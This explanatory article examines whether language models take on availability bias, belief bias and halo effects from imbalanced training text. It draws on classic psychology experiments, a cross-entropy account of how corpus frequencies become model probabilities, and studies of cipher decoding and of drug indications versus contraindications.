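# Cognitive biases that language models take from imbalanced training data: availability, belief and halo effects

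## The three biases in people, and what it means for a model to have them

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text will continue. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, which is a lopsided record of the world. Journalists write far more about murder than about diabetes, and a few famous universities appear far more often than the rest. Since about 2022, researchers have asked whether this imbalance gives models habits of judgment that resemble well-known human errors.

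Three cognitive biases have an obvious connection to skewed training text. Availability bias means judging something to be likelier, more common or more relevant than the evidence warrants because examples of it are easy to recall. Belief bias means accepting or rejecting an argument by how believable its conclusion is, rather than by whether it follows from the premises. The halo effect means letting a good impression of one attribute, such as fame, raise the judgment of an unrelated attribute. Psychologists identified all three in experiments on people, and the details of those experiments determine what anyone must show to attribute the same bias to a model.

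### Availability

In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) started from an old law of memory, that repetition strengthens associations. They proposed that people apply it in reverse, concluding that something is common if examples of it come to mind easily. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes recall easy.

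Fame is one such thing. In their best-known test, subjects listened to one of four recordings of 39 names. Two recordings had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two reversed the sexes. Elizabeth Taylor counted as very famous and Lana Turner as less famous. Afterwards, 99 subjects said whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 picked the sex with the more famous names, which was always the smaller group. Another 86 subjects wrote down the names they could remember. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

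Fame affected both memory and counting, but different people did the two tasks, so the experiment does not trace any one listener's wrong count to that listener's own recall. The experiment is a good template for the problem with language models because the names' fame came from outside the recording. Listeners were asked only about the recording, but the famous names were easier to remember because of years of exposure through newspapers and films, and that exposure affected a judgment to which it was irrelevant.

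People learn about most causes of death second-hand, so their judgments about them are a closer parallel to learning from text. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each of 106 pairs kills more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose stroke. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about twenty times as many.

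For *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then logged the deaths reported in two American newspapers on opposite coasts, in alternate months over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises the results. Diseases took about 16 times as many lives as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates of how often a cause kills correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported from it. Real death rates could explain some of that correlation by influencing both coverage and estimates, but holding them constant raised it to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. So among causes that kill similar numbers of people, readers tended to judge the heavily covered ones deadlier.

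Skewed coverage may not have caused these skewed judgments, although it looks like the cause and textbooks often present it as one. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that editors may print what readers already care about. A bigger problem now is that the pattern in people's judgments has not held up well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) applied the same analysis to the 1978 data and two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland. The media overplayed dramatic deaths in all three, but people's estimates showed the same bias only in the 1978 American data.

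Pachur reports the strength of evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without it. A factor of 1 favors neither model. For the claim that people overestimate dramatic causes relative to quiet ones, the factor was 8.2 in the 1978 data and about 0.2 in each of the others, which is moderate evidence against the distortion in those datasets. Three datasets are few, but most of the further datasets Pachur found, which recorded estimates without media coverage, show no such distortion either. The number of deaths people could recall among their own family and acquaintances did predict their estimates, with a factor of about 120 across the three datasets.

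News coverage of causes of death is clearly skewed. Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes an analysis of articles from 1999 to 2020 that found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Terrorism therefore received over 11,000 times as much coverage per death as heart disease.

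Pachur's explanation is that people keep some track of where their examples came from and discount the ones from the news. If that is right, the reassuring result for people doesn't carry over to models, which have no examples from family and acquaintances to weigh against what they read. Psychologists call the failure to consider where one's information came from and how good it is "metacognitive myopia". *Metacognitive Myopia in LLMs* (2024) applies the term to language models and argues that earlier explanations put too much weight on the training data and too little on how models process it.

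### Belief bias

The standard experiment on belief bias uses syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one example, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is obviously true, and most people accept the argument. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every addictive thing were a cigarette.

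Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), crossed the two properties, so that valid and invalid arguments each came with believable and unbelievable conclusions. They told people to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Pooled over three experiments, people accepted the conclusions at these rates:

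| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

A perfect logician would have 100% across the top row and 0% across the bottom. The real subjects did respond to logic, since validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points, averaged over the two columns. But believability, which should have made no difference, raised it by 47 points. Its effect was larger for invalid arguments (61 points) than for valid ones (33 points), and the most common error was accepting an invalid argument for a conclusion people already believed.

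The experiment used beliefs people already held and did not vary how they had acquired them. So it did not test whether hearing a claim more often makes people more willing to accept a bad argument for it, which is the question that matters for a bias that comes from data.

### The halo effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after studying how army officers rated the men under them. The officers were supposed to score each quality separately, but their scores for different qualities were correlated. For one set of three raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual qualities, and concluded that each officer had formed an overall impression of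 a man and let it influence the other ratings.

A correlation can't fully establish this, because fit soldiers may really lead somewhat better, in which case part of the 0.39 correlation reflects a real difference. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem in *The Halo Effect* (1977) by having students rate the same man. They filmed two interviews with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. He acted warmly in one and coldly in the other, and each of 118 students saw one of the films. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His mannerisms may well have changed with the act, so the ratings of his appearance and accent are better evidence.

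The students were also unaware of this influence. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his irritating accent and looks had made them like him less. So asking a judge whether prestige or charm affected a rating is a poor test. A better test is to change only the irrelevant attribute and see whether the rating changes.

The definition of the halo effect is harder to apply to models, because the supposedly irrelevant attribute is usually prestige, such as a famous author's name on an unchanged essay. A famous name may be some evidence that an essay is good, at least for a reader who has no time to read it properly, whereas an instructor's warmth is no evidence about his accent.

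### What "bias" claims when the judge is a model

A model's habits could come from different parts of its training. The training corpus is the text the model learns from, mostly web pages, books and code. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in that corpus. The result is called a base model. Developers then usually turn the base model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on example requests and answers.

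In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad follows a common account in which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, a standard that the judgment ought to meet. A model's answers can therefore lean one way without being biased, and anyone alleging a bias has to name the norm. The norms were easy to name in the experiments above: a count for the recorded names, mortality statistics for causes of death, and logical validity for syllogisms. Disputes start when the norm is less clear. Thorstad, for instance, defends some belief-driven reasoning, arguing that probability may be a better standard for it than logic.

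Many philosophers doubt that norms of reasoning apply to language models, because models may lack consciousness, unified agency or any real grasp of a norm. Thorstad avoids this question with what he calls a surrogate account, under which a model has a cognitive bias if its behaviour would amount to that bias in a person. In his example, a model given the list of names under similar conditions shows availability bias if it also replies that the sex with the more famous names is more numerous, whether or not the model has an inner life.

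One could object that models might answer to norms unlike ours. Thorstad replies that anyone who believes this has little reason to look for human biases in models, which seems right. The account does not excuse every apparent bias in models, either. In a summary of an earlier version of the work, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Thorstad accepted that models show real and undesirable framing effects, meaning that their choices change when the same options are worded differently. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) recommends a pragmatic approach to models, similar to that of social scientists, who have long had to decide when strange behaviour in another culture counts as irrational.

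The phrase "under similar conditions" is the harder part of the surrogate account to apply. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects heard each name once and had to rely on memory, whereas a model given the same list in its prompt has all 39 names in front of it when it answers. If the model still miscounts, its error is harder to attribute to limited memory than the listeners' errors were. If it counts correctly, we learn little about how it would do on a question it has to answer from what it absorbed in training.

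Thorstad notes that psychologists who study availability now separate the feeling of ease during recall from the content recalled. Nobody knows how to check a model for the feeling, but researchers can measure which answers it produces and how readily. Relying on that kind of availability is often reasonable.

Thorstad follows another philosopher, Gabbrielle Johnson, in separating biased input, biased process and biased output, along with any action that follows. In the causes-of-death example, newspapers full of homicides are a biased input. Treating ease of recall as a measure of frequency, wherever the examples came from, is a biased process. The belief that homicide kills more people than diabetes, which Slovic and colleagues found in their subjects, is a biased output.

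Biased input, biased processing and biased output don't always occur together. Slovic and colleagues allowed that their subjects might have been judging about as well as anyone could from an unrepresentative sample, in which case the input and output were biased but the processing was mostly sound. Pachur's German and Swiss subjects had biased input and, on this measure, unbiased output. Thorstad leaves inputs aside because the need for representative data is already familiar. But when a bias supposedly comes from the corpus, the main question is how the input leads to the output.

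Published work on models often fails to separate a bias in a model's behaviour from its cause in the training data. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, define availability in models as a tendency to draw heavily on information that the training data repeats often. Under that definition, every case of availability bias comes from the training data, whether or not anyone has checked. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests on 20 models and found evidence of all 30 biases they tested for in at least some of the models. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a decision that differ only in the part meant to trigger the bias. The results are good evidence about the models' behaviour, but the tests do not examine whether the biases came from training, which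 the paper's introduction presents as likely.

Whether a model shows a bias and whether its training data caused that bias are separate questions that need different evidence. A model shows the bias if its answer departs from a stated norm when only the fame, the believability or the prestige changes. The training data caused the bias if the same model, trained on text without the skew, would have answered differently. Showing that a model has the bias doesn't establish that the data caused it, because instruction tuning or the wording of the test could produce the same answers. Nor does documenting a skew in the corpus establish that the model has the bias.

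## How skewed text could become skewed judgment

The simplest explanation for all three biases is that a model trained to predict text learns the proportions of the text rather than those of the world. The argument is mostly arithmetic, which is sound, but it is less certain how closely real models fit it, because they have to generalise beyond their training sentences and developers train them further before release.

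### From word counts to probabilities

During pretraining, a model reads a passage and, at each position, gives a probability to every word that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would give the actual next word a higher probability another time. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual word, so confident mistakes get large penalties. The average penalty over the corpus is the cross-entropy.

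Suppose "bread and" appears 100 times in a corpus, 70 times before "butter" and 30 times before "jam". A model that gives butter 70% and jam 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. Moving to 90% and 10% raises the penalty to 0.76, and hedging at 50% each raises it to 0.69. No split does better than 70 and 30. In general, let p(y | x) be the share of the time that continuation y follows context x in the corpus, and let q(y | x) be the model's probability for it. Then:

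average penalty = −Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the corpus. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) measures the mismatch between the corpus distribution p and the model distribution q, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when they are identical. So the best possible next-word predictor reproduces the corpus's conditional frequencies.

Truth plays no part in this. What connects the corpus to the world is how much people write about each case of something:

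p_corpus(y | x) ∝ p_world(y | x) × r(y | x)

Here r is the chance that someone writes about a case, or the average number of texts per case if people can write about the same case more than once. Only the ratios between values of r matter. If every death led to 50 texts regardless of its cause, r would cancel out and the corpus would be a fair sample of deaths.

An invented example shows what happens when r varies:

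| | Deaths | Texts per death | Mentions | Share of deaths | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 900 | 1 | 900 | 90% | 31% |
| Cause B | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 69% |

A faithful predictor completing "The patient died of" gives cause B a probability of 69%, although the true figure is 10%. The 69% is correct as a prediction of text. The answers a user sees can be even more lopsided. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) lists the usual ways of turning probabilities into text, including always taking the most probable next word. With that setting, the model names cause B every time.

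Dividing the mentions by r gives 900 / 1 = 900 and 2,000 / 20 = 100, which restores the correct shares of 90% and 10%. But finding r requires an independent count of the cases as well as the mentions. Governments count deaths, but nobody counts uneventful flights by nervous passengers or sound papers that no one discussed. Anyone who had those counts could use them directly and would have little need for the model's estimate.

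A corpus also mixes many sources, each with its own reporting habits:

p_corpus(y | x) = Σ w_s(x) × p_s(y | x)

The weight w_s(x) is the share of context x's appearances that come from source s. Suppose newspapers have the skew in the table and medical bulletins mention deaths in their true proportions. If newspapers supply nine tenths of the relevant text, the predictor gives cause B 63%, and if they supply half, it gives 39%. But the weights depend on the context. After a phrase that only a bulletin would use, nearly all the weight falls on bulletins, and the predictor gives cause B about 10%. So the same model can give either the skewed answer or the right one, depending on how the question is worded.

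### What people leave out

Researchers ran into this problem before large language models existed, when they tried to collect everyday facts automatically from text. Much of that work assumed that people write about things roughly as often as they happen. Gordon and Van Durme questioned this assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, and called the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples: motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news text mentions plane crashes far more.

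People also distort text in the opposite way, by omitting the obvious. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, roughly that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Few listeners need to hear that a banana is yellow. The paper's counts show that writers mention an object's colour less often when it has one typical colour than when it comes in several. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) points out that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books corpus. In that paper's test, RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, ranked green first as the colour of most bananas.

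Availability bias could therefore arise because dramatic cases have a high r or because ordinary ones have a low r. The second problem may be harder to fix. If nobody writes a fact down, its r is zero, and no correction can recover it from the counts.

People who rely on language for information have a similar problem. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about the usual colours of animals are consistent with the inadequate colour information in what sighted people say. Any learner that relies on descriptions seems to face this risk.

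Liu and colleagues tested how closely models follow the counts by asking them for the typical colour of 521 objects and comparing the answers with human judgments. Picking the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in Google Books gave the right answer 36% of the time, and three small models scored between 32% and 38%. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, reached 56%. The gap was wider for objects with a single typical colour, where reporting bias should cause the most errors. On these, the Google Books method scored 44%, and GPT-3 scored 82% after seeing five examples in the prompt. As Google's PaLM model grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its answers moved closer to human judgments and slightly further from the book counts.

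These results rule out the crude theory that a large model repeats whatever words most often appear side by side. They are less of a problem for the cross-entropy argument, because "most bananas are" is a different context from "she ate a", and people who write "most" are usually describing the typical case. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that Google Books may differ from the models' training text.

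But if defenders of the theory can always reply that someone counted the wrong context, no result could count against it. Long passages almost never recur word for word, so most prompts have no exact matches to count, and the model has to generalise from similar passages. The mathematics does not determine which passages a real network treats as similar.

### Praise that follows a name

Frequent mention in a corpus does not by itself lead a model to judge someone more favorably. Suppose half the papers from a famous laboratory and half the papers from an obscure one are good, and commentators write ten texts about each of the famous laboratory's papers but only one about each of the obscure laboratory's. Praise still makes up half of the comments on each laboratory, so the difference in volume cancels out once the context includes the laboratory's name.

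A halo requires slanted coverage. If the famous laboratory's good papers get 30 texts each and its bad ones get 10, praise makes up 75% of the comments, and the model starts out at 3 to 1 in favour of that laboratory's next paper. Its verdict then depends on how well it can read the paper itself:

odds(good | paper, name) = odds(good | name) × strength of the evidence in the paper

This simple version assumes that the paper's content is equally good evidence whoever wrote it. A 3 to 1 head start from the author's name makes no practical difference if the content points to a bad paper by 1,000 to 1, but it can determine the judgment if the content is hard to assess. The theory therefore predicts the strongest halo effects where quality is hardest to judge from the text. A judge told to grade only the text should start at even odds, so any head start from the name is then a bias.

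The corpus could also teach a halo effect more directly. Human reviewers are impressed by famous names, and a model that predicts their reviews well will also predict this bias. Balanced coverage of good and bad papers would not remove the effect.

The amount of text about a subject matters for some questions. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) imagine a country where people write twice as much praise and twice as much criticism of the governing party as of the opposition. The governing party looks better when a user asks about the parties' advantages, because it gets two thirds of the praise, but looks worse when the user asks about their disadvantages. A halo effect would favour the better-known party under both wordings, so asking the question both ways should distinguish it from the effect of volume.

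Scholten and colleagues also suggest a possible source of slant. The good things people say about the wealthy, such as gifts to their home town and support for the arts, resemble one another more than the bad things, which range from tax evasion to factory conditions. Models might therefore absorb the praise as the more coherent pattern. This is plausible, but Scholten and colleagues do not test it on a model.

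### Arguments with true premises

Belief bias needs a different explanation, since it doesn't involve events that people report too often. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) found that validity and plausibility were closely aligned inside several models. They conjecture that most valid arguments in text are also sound, meaning that their premises are true as well. Training text would then contain few valid arguments with false premises, and models would learn to associate validity with plausibility. They raise this in their discussion of limitations and say they have no evidence on why models conflate the two.

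The conjecture is easier to assess with some invented numbers. Suppose a corpus contains 100 arguments:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 88 | 2 |
| Invalid argument | 2 | 8 |

A model that ignores logic and checks only whether the conclusion is true would sort 96 of the 100 arguments correctly. Only the other four would train it to distinguish a valid argument from a true conclusion. Psychologists who study belief bias balance valid and invalid arguments across believable and unbelievable conclusions, and on such a test the same shortcut gets only half the answers right. A habit that causes few errors on ordinary text could therefore look like a severe bias in an experiment.

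It is unclear whether real text looks like this. Mathematicians routinely assume something false to refute it, and logic textbooks are full of valid arguments about absurd things. Another possible explanation is that people show belief bias too, and models learn it directly from people's written verdicts on one another's arguments. Both explanations trace the bias to the training data, but they suggest different remedies. Developers should add valid arguments with false premises if Bertolazzi and colleagues are right, but would need to correct the human verdicts if models are copying them.

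### Using a sample without asking how it was drawn

Scholten and colleagues attribute the problem to both skewed data and metacognitive myopia. They argue that models lack monitoring, which would detect unreliable information, and control, which would discount it. In the notation above, a myopic model uses p_corpus without dividing it by r.

Repetition is one of the five symptoms they describe. In their example, a model draws on three texts to say whether a government should increase military spending. The texts contain four distinct arguments for an increase and six against. All four arguments for an increase appear in every text, but only two of the arguments against it do, and the other four appear in just one text each. Counting every appearance gives 12 for and 10 against, so repetition alone reverses the balance.

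Chang and Bergen note that developers already avoid showing a model the same example twice where possible. The model can still see the same story many times if many outlets have rewritten it, and Scholten and colleagues cite an estimate that only 33% of online news articles are original.

What people don't write also skews the training data. On programming forums, people usually reply to a question only if they know the answer, so a model trained on those forums learns from many answers and very few admissions of ignorance, even for questions that almost nobody could answer. Scholten and colleagues suggest this is why models seldom say they don't know.

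Their account does not seem to be an alternative to explanations based on data. In the worked example, the 69% figure arises only if the corpus is skewed and the predictor does not correct for the skew. Either balanced reporting or dividing by r would remove the error.

They also go too far in claiming that models treat everything they read in training as true. The same sentence would end differently on a conspiracy forum than in a medical journal, so next-word training rewards a model for identifying the kind of source, but not for preferring the accurate one. A model that can recognise a kind of source may still be unable to name a real one. When Berberette and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small 2023 model, for a citation to support its description of detritivores, it cited a paper that does not exist.

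### Embers of autoregression

If models absorb the corpus's proportions, when should those proportions affect a task that has nothing to do with frequency? McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) address this in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Autoregression here means predicting each next word from the words before it. Their analysis starts from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

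The last term, P(output), is how likely the output is as text, whatever the question. In a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, only one message fits a given coded text, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other message and P(output) should make no difference. But a model's estimates are imperfect and leave some probability on wrong messages.

Suppose a model is decoding a cipher, and the correct message is so unusual that a wrong one is 1,000 times more likely as ordinary English. If the model's reading of the cipher favours the correct message by 10,000 to 1, the correct message is 10 times more likely overall. If a less reliable reading favours it by only 100 to 1, the wrong message is 10 times more likely.

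McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks and found the predicted pattern in most of them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded the 13-place cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. In one case, it wrote that some people's names "were changed for security reasons" when the correct word was "chanted". Accuracy also depended on how common the shift was. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places are the most common in C4, a public collection of web text, and GPT-4 scored at least 50% on all three and under 3% on every other shift. When it failed on a rare shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as "To be or not to be".

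These errors closely resemble availability bias. The prompt contains everything needed for the right answer, but the model gives a more familiar one. According to the analysis, this should happen when the model is unsure.

When McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had the two OpenAI models spell 1,000 words for *Embers of Autoregression*, an earlier and longer version of the paper, both scored above 99%. This weakens the objection that ciphers are an unfair test because language models process chunks of words rather than letters. A better objection is that nobody outside the companies can count the text these models learned from. McCoy and colleagues instead used C4 to estimate how common each task is, and an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely each sentence is. Both are reasonable substitutes for the actual training data.

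Models have improved greatly since then, partly because developers now train them to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tasks with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% on the much rarer task of using the second letter. But its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

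o1-preview generated far more hidden reasoning for the rare version of the acronym task than for the common one, even though it scored similarly on both. It also sorted lists equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order until McCoy and colleagues used lists in which every word began with the same letter. On those harder lists, it did substantially better in alphabetical order, so a perfect score on an easier task can hide a bias that appears on a harder one.

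Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that is not a specialised reasoner. When the letters were shifted three places, it decoded all 25 texts made of English words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. They think the model had memorised the encoded forms of common words. A general preference for familiar output would produce the same result, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

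No one appears to have rerun these tasks directly on the newest models. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-5, Grok 4 and other models tasks with a single correct answer, such as arithmetic, and did not let them use tools. Accuracy was high on short sequences but dropped sharply beyond a certain length. So these models still became unreliable on simple tasks that were long enough, which is the condition McCoy and colleagues' analysis requires. The study did not vary how common the answers were, so it cannot show whether the errors favoured familiar text.

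Impressive reasoning does not settle the matter either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open mathematical problem in a single attempt in May 2026, but still describes the scientific interpretation of such models as confusing.

### Where the theory stops

A model's default answers can understate what it has learned. In the colour experiment, the largest PaLM model got 43% right with no examples and 64% with one example in the prompt. Its training was the same in both cases, so the skew in its corpus cannot by itself explain the lower score.

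Developers also change the corpus before training by removing spam and duplicates, and they may give extra weight to sources they consider reliable. The proportions in the training data therefore differ from those of the open web. In the notation above, developers are adjusting w_s. This helps only if some source has the right proportions, so it can't restore obvious facts that every source omits. Even with an accurate source, it may not help enough, since cause B still got 39% when accurate bulletins made up half of the text.

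Training after pretraining complicates matters further. McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their original analysis because they conjectured that next-word prediction, which lasts much longer, shapes a model more. That argument seems weak, since a short period of training could have a large effect if it only has to select among patterns the model already has, for instance by teaching it to answer questions about death in the style of a medical bulletin. However, o1-preview still did better on likely messages than on unlikely ones after extensive training in reasoning.

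Later training can also introduce biases. Developers often use human ratings to decide which answers to reinforce, and Scholten and colleagues point out that the raters are biased too. If raters prefer answers that mention famous people or reach believable conclusions, a model could acquire a halo effect or a belief bias even with a perfectly balanced corpus.

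## Counts of the text set against what models know

If a model takes on the proportions of its training text, it should know best what people write about most. To check this, researchers compare how often a fact appears in the text with how often the model gets it right. The model's accuracy is easy to measure, but to count appearances, researchers have to study the few models whose training text is public or use a substitute such as Wikipedia.

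If a model does worse on facts that appear less often in its training text, this can reflect either ignorance or availability bias. The model may simply not know a rare fact, as a student may never have heard of a minor battle, and that ignorance is not a bias. Availability bias requires the model's errors to lean towards something more common. Most counting studies measure ignorance, so showing bias requires further analysis.

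### Common facts and rare ones

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this kind, found that models did better on numerical problems when the numbers involved were common in the training text. Addition works the same way for every number, so a model that had fully learned the procedure would show no such pattern. Razeghi and colleagues pointed out that even the frequency of single numbers makes a difference, in reply to an earlier argument that GPT-3 could not have memorised its arithmetic because exact sums rarely appear in its training data. They recommended checking a model's results against such counts before crediting it with reasoning.

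A year later, Kandpal and colleagues extended the idea to factual questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). Models answered more accurately when the training corpus contained more relevant documents, and even large models struggled with facts that rarely appeared there. Scale has not solved the problem, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia describe failures on rare facts as persistent in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

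Because the training text of nanochat, a small open model, is known, *NanoKnow* (2026) could count how many training documents contain the answer to each question. The model's accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five.

All these studies share the weakness that they compare different facts. A question about a famous person may be easier than one about an obscure person for reasons that have little to do with repetition. For instance, the answer may be easier to guess.

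### What drugs treat and whom they harm

*LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing a drug's indications (the diseases it treats) with its contraindications (the conditions that make it dangerous to take). For example, metformin treats type 2 diabetes, while ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, is dangerous for people with myasthenia gravis because it can worsen their muscle weakness. When an indication and a contraindication belong to the same drug, the drug's fame can't explain why a text includes one and omits the other.

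Rayeed and colleagues started from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases, and randomly picked three uses and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs, which gave them 1,722 facts of each kind. They then searched for the disease names in each drug's Wikipedia article and in 40 abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research. Half the abstracts came from a search about treatment and half from a search about harm, so that the search would not favour benefits. A broader term did not count as a match, so an article that mentioned only liver disease was not counted as mentioning cirrhosis.

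To combine the drugs, they used the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio. For each drug, let U⁺ and U⁻ be the numbers of uses that the text names and omits, let C⁺ and C⁻ be the same for contraindications, and let N be the drug's total number of facts. Then:

odds ratio = Σ (U⁺ × C⁻ / N) ÷ Σ (U⁻ × C⁺ / N)

Both sums run over all the drugs. The formula can be read as a count of pairs. Matching each of a drug's three uses with each of its three contraindications makes nine pairs. U⁺ × C⁻ is the number of pairs in which the text mentions only the use, and U⁻ × C⁺ is the number in which it mentions only the contraindication. If an article mentions two of the three uses and one of the three contraindications, it mentions only the use in four pairs, only the contraindication in one, and both or neither in the remaining four.

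Every drug here has six facts, so N cancels, and the odds ratio is the total number of pairs that favour the use divided by the total number that favour the contraindication. A long article on a famous drug that names all six facts adds nothing to either total, and neither does a short article that names none. A ratio of 1 means the text favours neither uses nor contraindications.

| Text | Uses named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio |
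|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.33% | 9.81% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.31% | 11.44% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.04% | 15.91% | 2.19 |
| Official drug labels (472 drugs) | 23.73% | 22.88% | 1.05 |

The last row covers the labels that the US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to provide, which Rayeed and colleagues found for 472 of the drugs. Its ratio of 1.05 is statistically indistinguishable from 1. So manufacturers do write contraindications down, while people writing encyclopedia articles and research abstracts leave them out. This is the kind of reporting bias the theory requires.

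An article can name a disease without stating the fact. Rayeed and colleagues therefore used a language model to check the matching sentences, and its judgments agreed with the majority of four human readers on 95.5% of a sample. When they counted only sentences that stated the right relationship, the ratio was 2.70 for Wikipedia, 2.09 for PubMed and 0.88 for the labels.

List length is a more serious worry. PrimeKG records about three times as many contraindications as uses, and a summary can't mention everything on a long list. The gap on Wikipedia is 13.9 percentage points for drugs with three to five recorded facts of the relevant kind, but 1.6 points for drugs with 13 or more. Contraindications are still less likely to appear when a regression holds the number of facts fixed, so list length doesn't explain the whole gap.

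The word "contraindication" is also too strong for most of what the study counts. The contraindications section of the drug labels names only 2.6% of the contraindications that Rayeed and colleagues took from PrimeKG. Of the others that the labels cover, most appear under warnings and precautions. The human readers likewise classed over 80% of the matching sentences as warnings or precautions and only about a tenth as outright prohibitions. The study therefore mostly measures how well texts cover conditions that call for caution. Gaps in that coverage are still important, but less alarming than missing prohibitions.

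Rayeed and colleagues checked whether their method itself creates gaps by applying it to Hetionet, another database, which distinguishes drugs that treat a disease from drugs that only relieve its symptoms. Both are benefits, so a sound method should find little difference. Overall it found almost none, with 57.3% of the first kind and 56.1% of the second named in Wikipedia.

But the main result rests on the within-drug odds ratio, which was 2.48 on Hetionet, slightly higher than the 2.43 that the study treats as evidence of a gap. Only 51 drugs had both kinds of link, and the difference was not significant after controlling for the number of facts (p = 0.16). Rayeed and colleagues count this as a pass, but it is a weak one. The drug labels are a better control because they went through the same matching procedure and showed no gap.

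### How much the models knew about the drugs

Rayeed and colleagues then tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, with closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. Each question offered the correct disease and four random ones, so guessing would score 20%. They asked 600 questions about each kind of fact.

As the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, their accuracy on uses rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, while their accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%. Off-label uses, for which doctors prescribe a drug without formal approval, fell between the two in both text coverage and accuracy. A larger model can memorise more of its training text, but that helps little if the text rarely contains the fact.

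This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. Qwen's training corpus is unknown, so Rayeed and colleagues used Wikipedia and PubMed as stand-ins. They also tested a model from the OLMo-2 family, whose training corpus is public. As a next step, they suggest counting the drug facts in that corpus, which would test the explanation much more directly.

The gap remains even among the facts that Wikipedia names, where the simple version of the theory predicts it should shrink. On those facts, the largest Qwen model scored 84.2% on uses and 40.0% on contraindications. The contraindications score is based on only 40 questions, so it could easily be off by 15 points, but sampling error of that size can't explain a 44-point gap.

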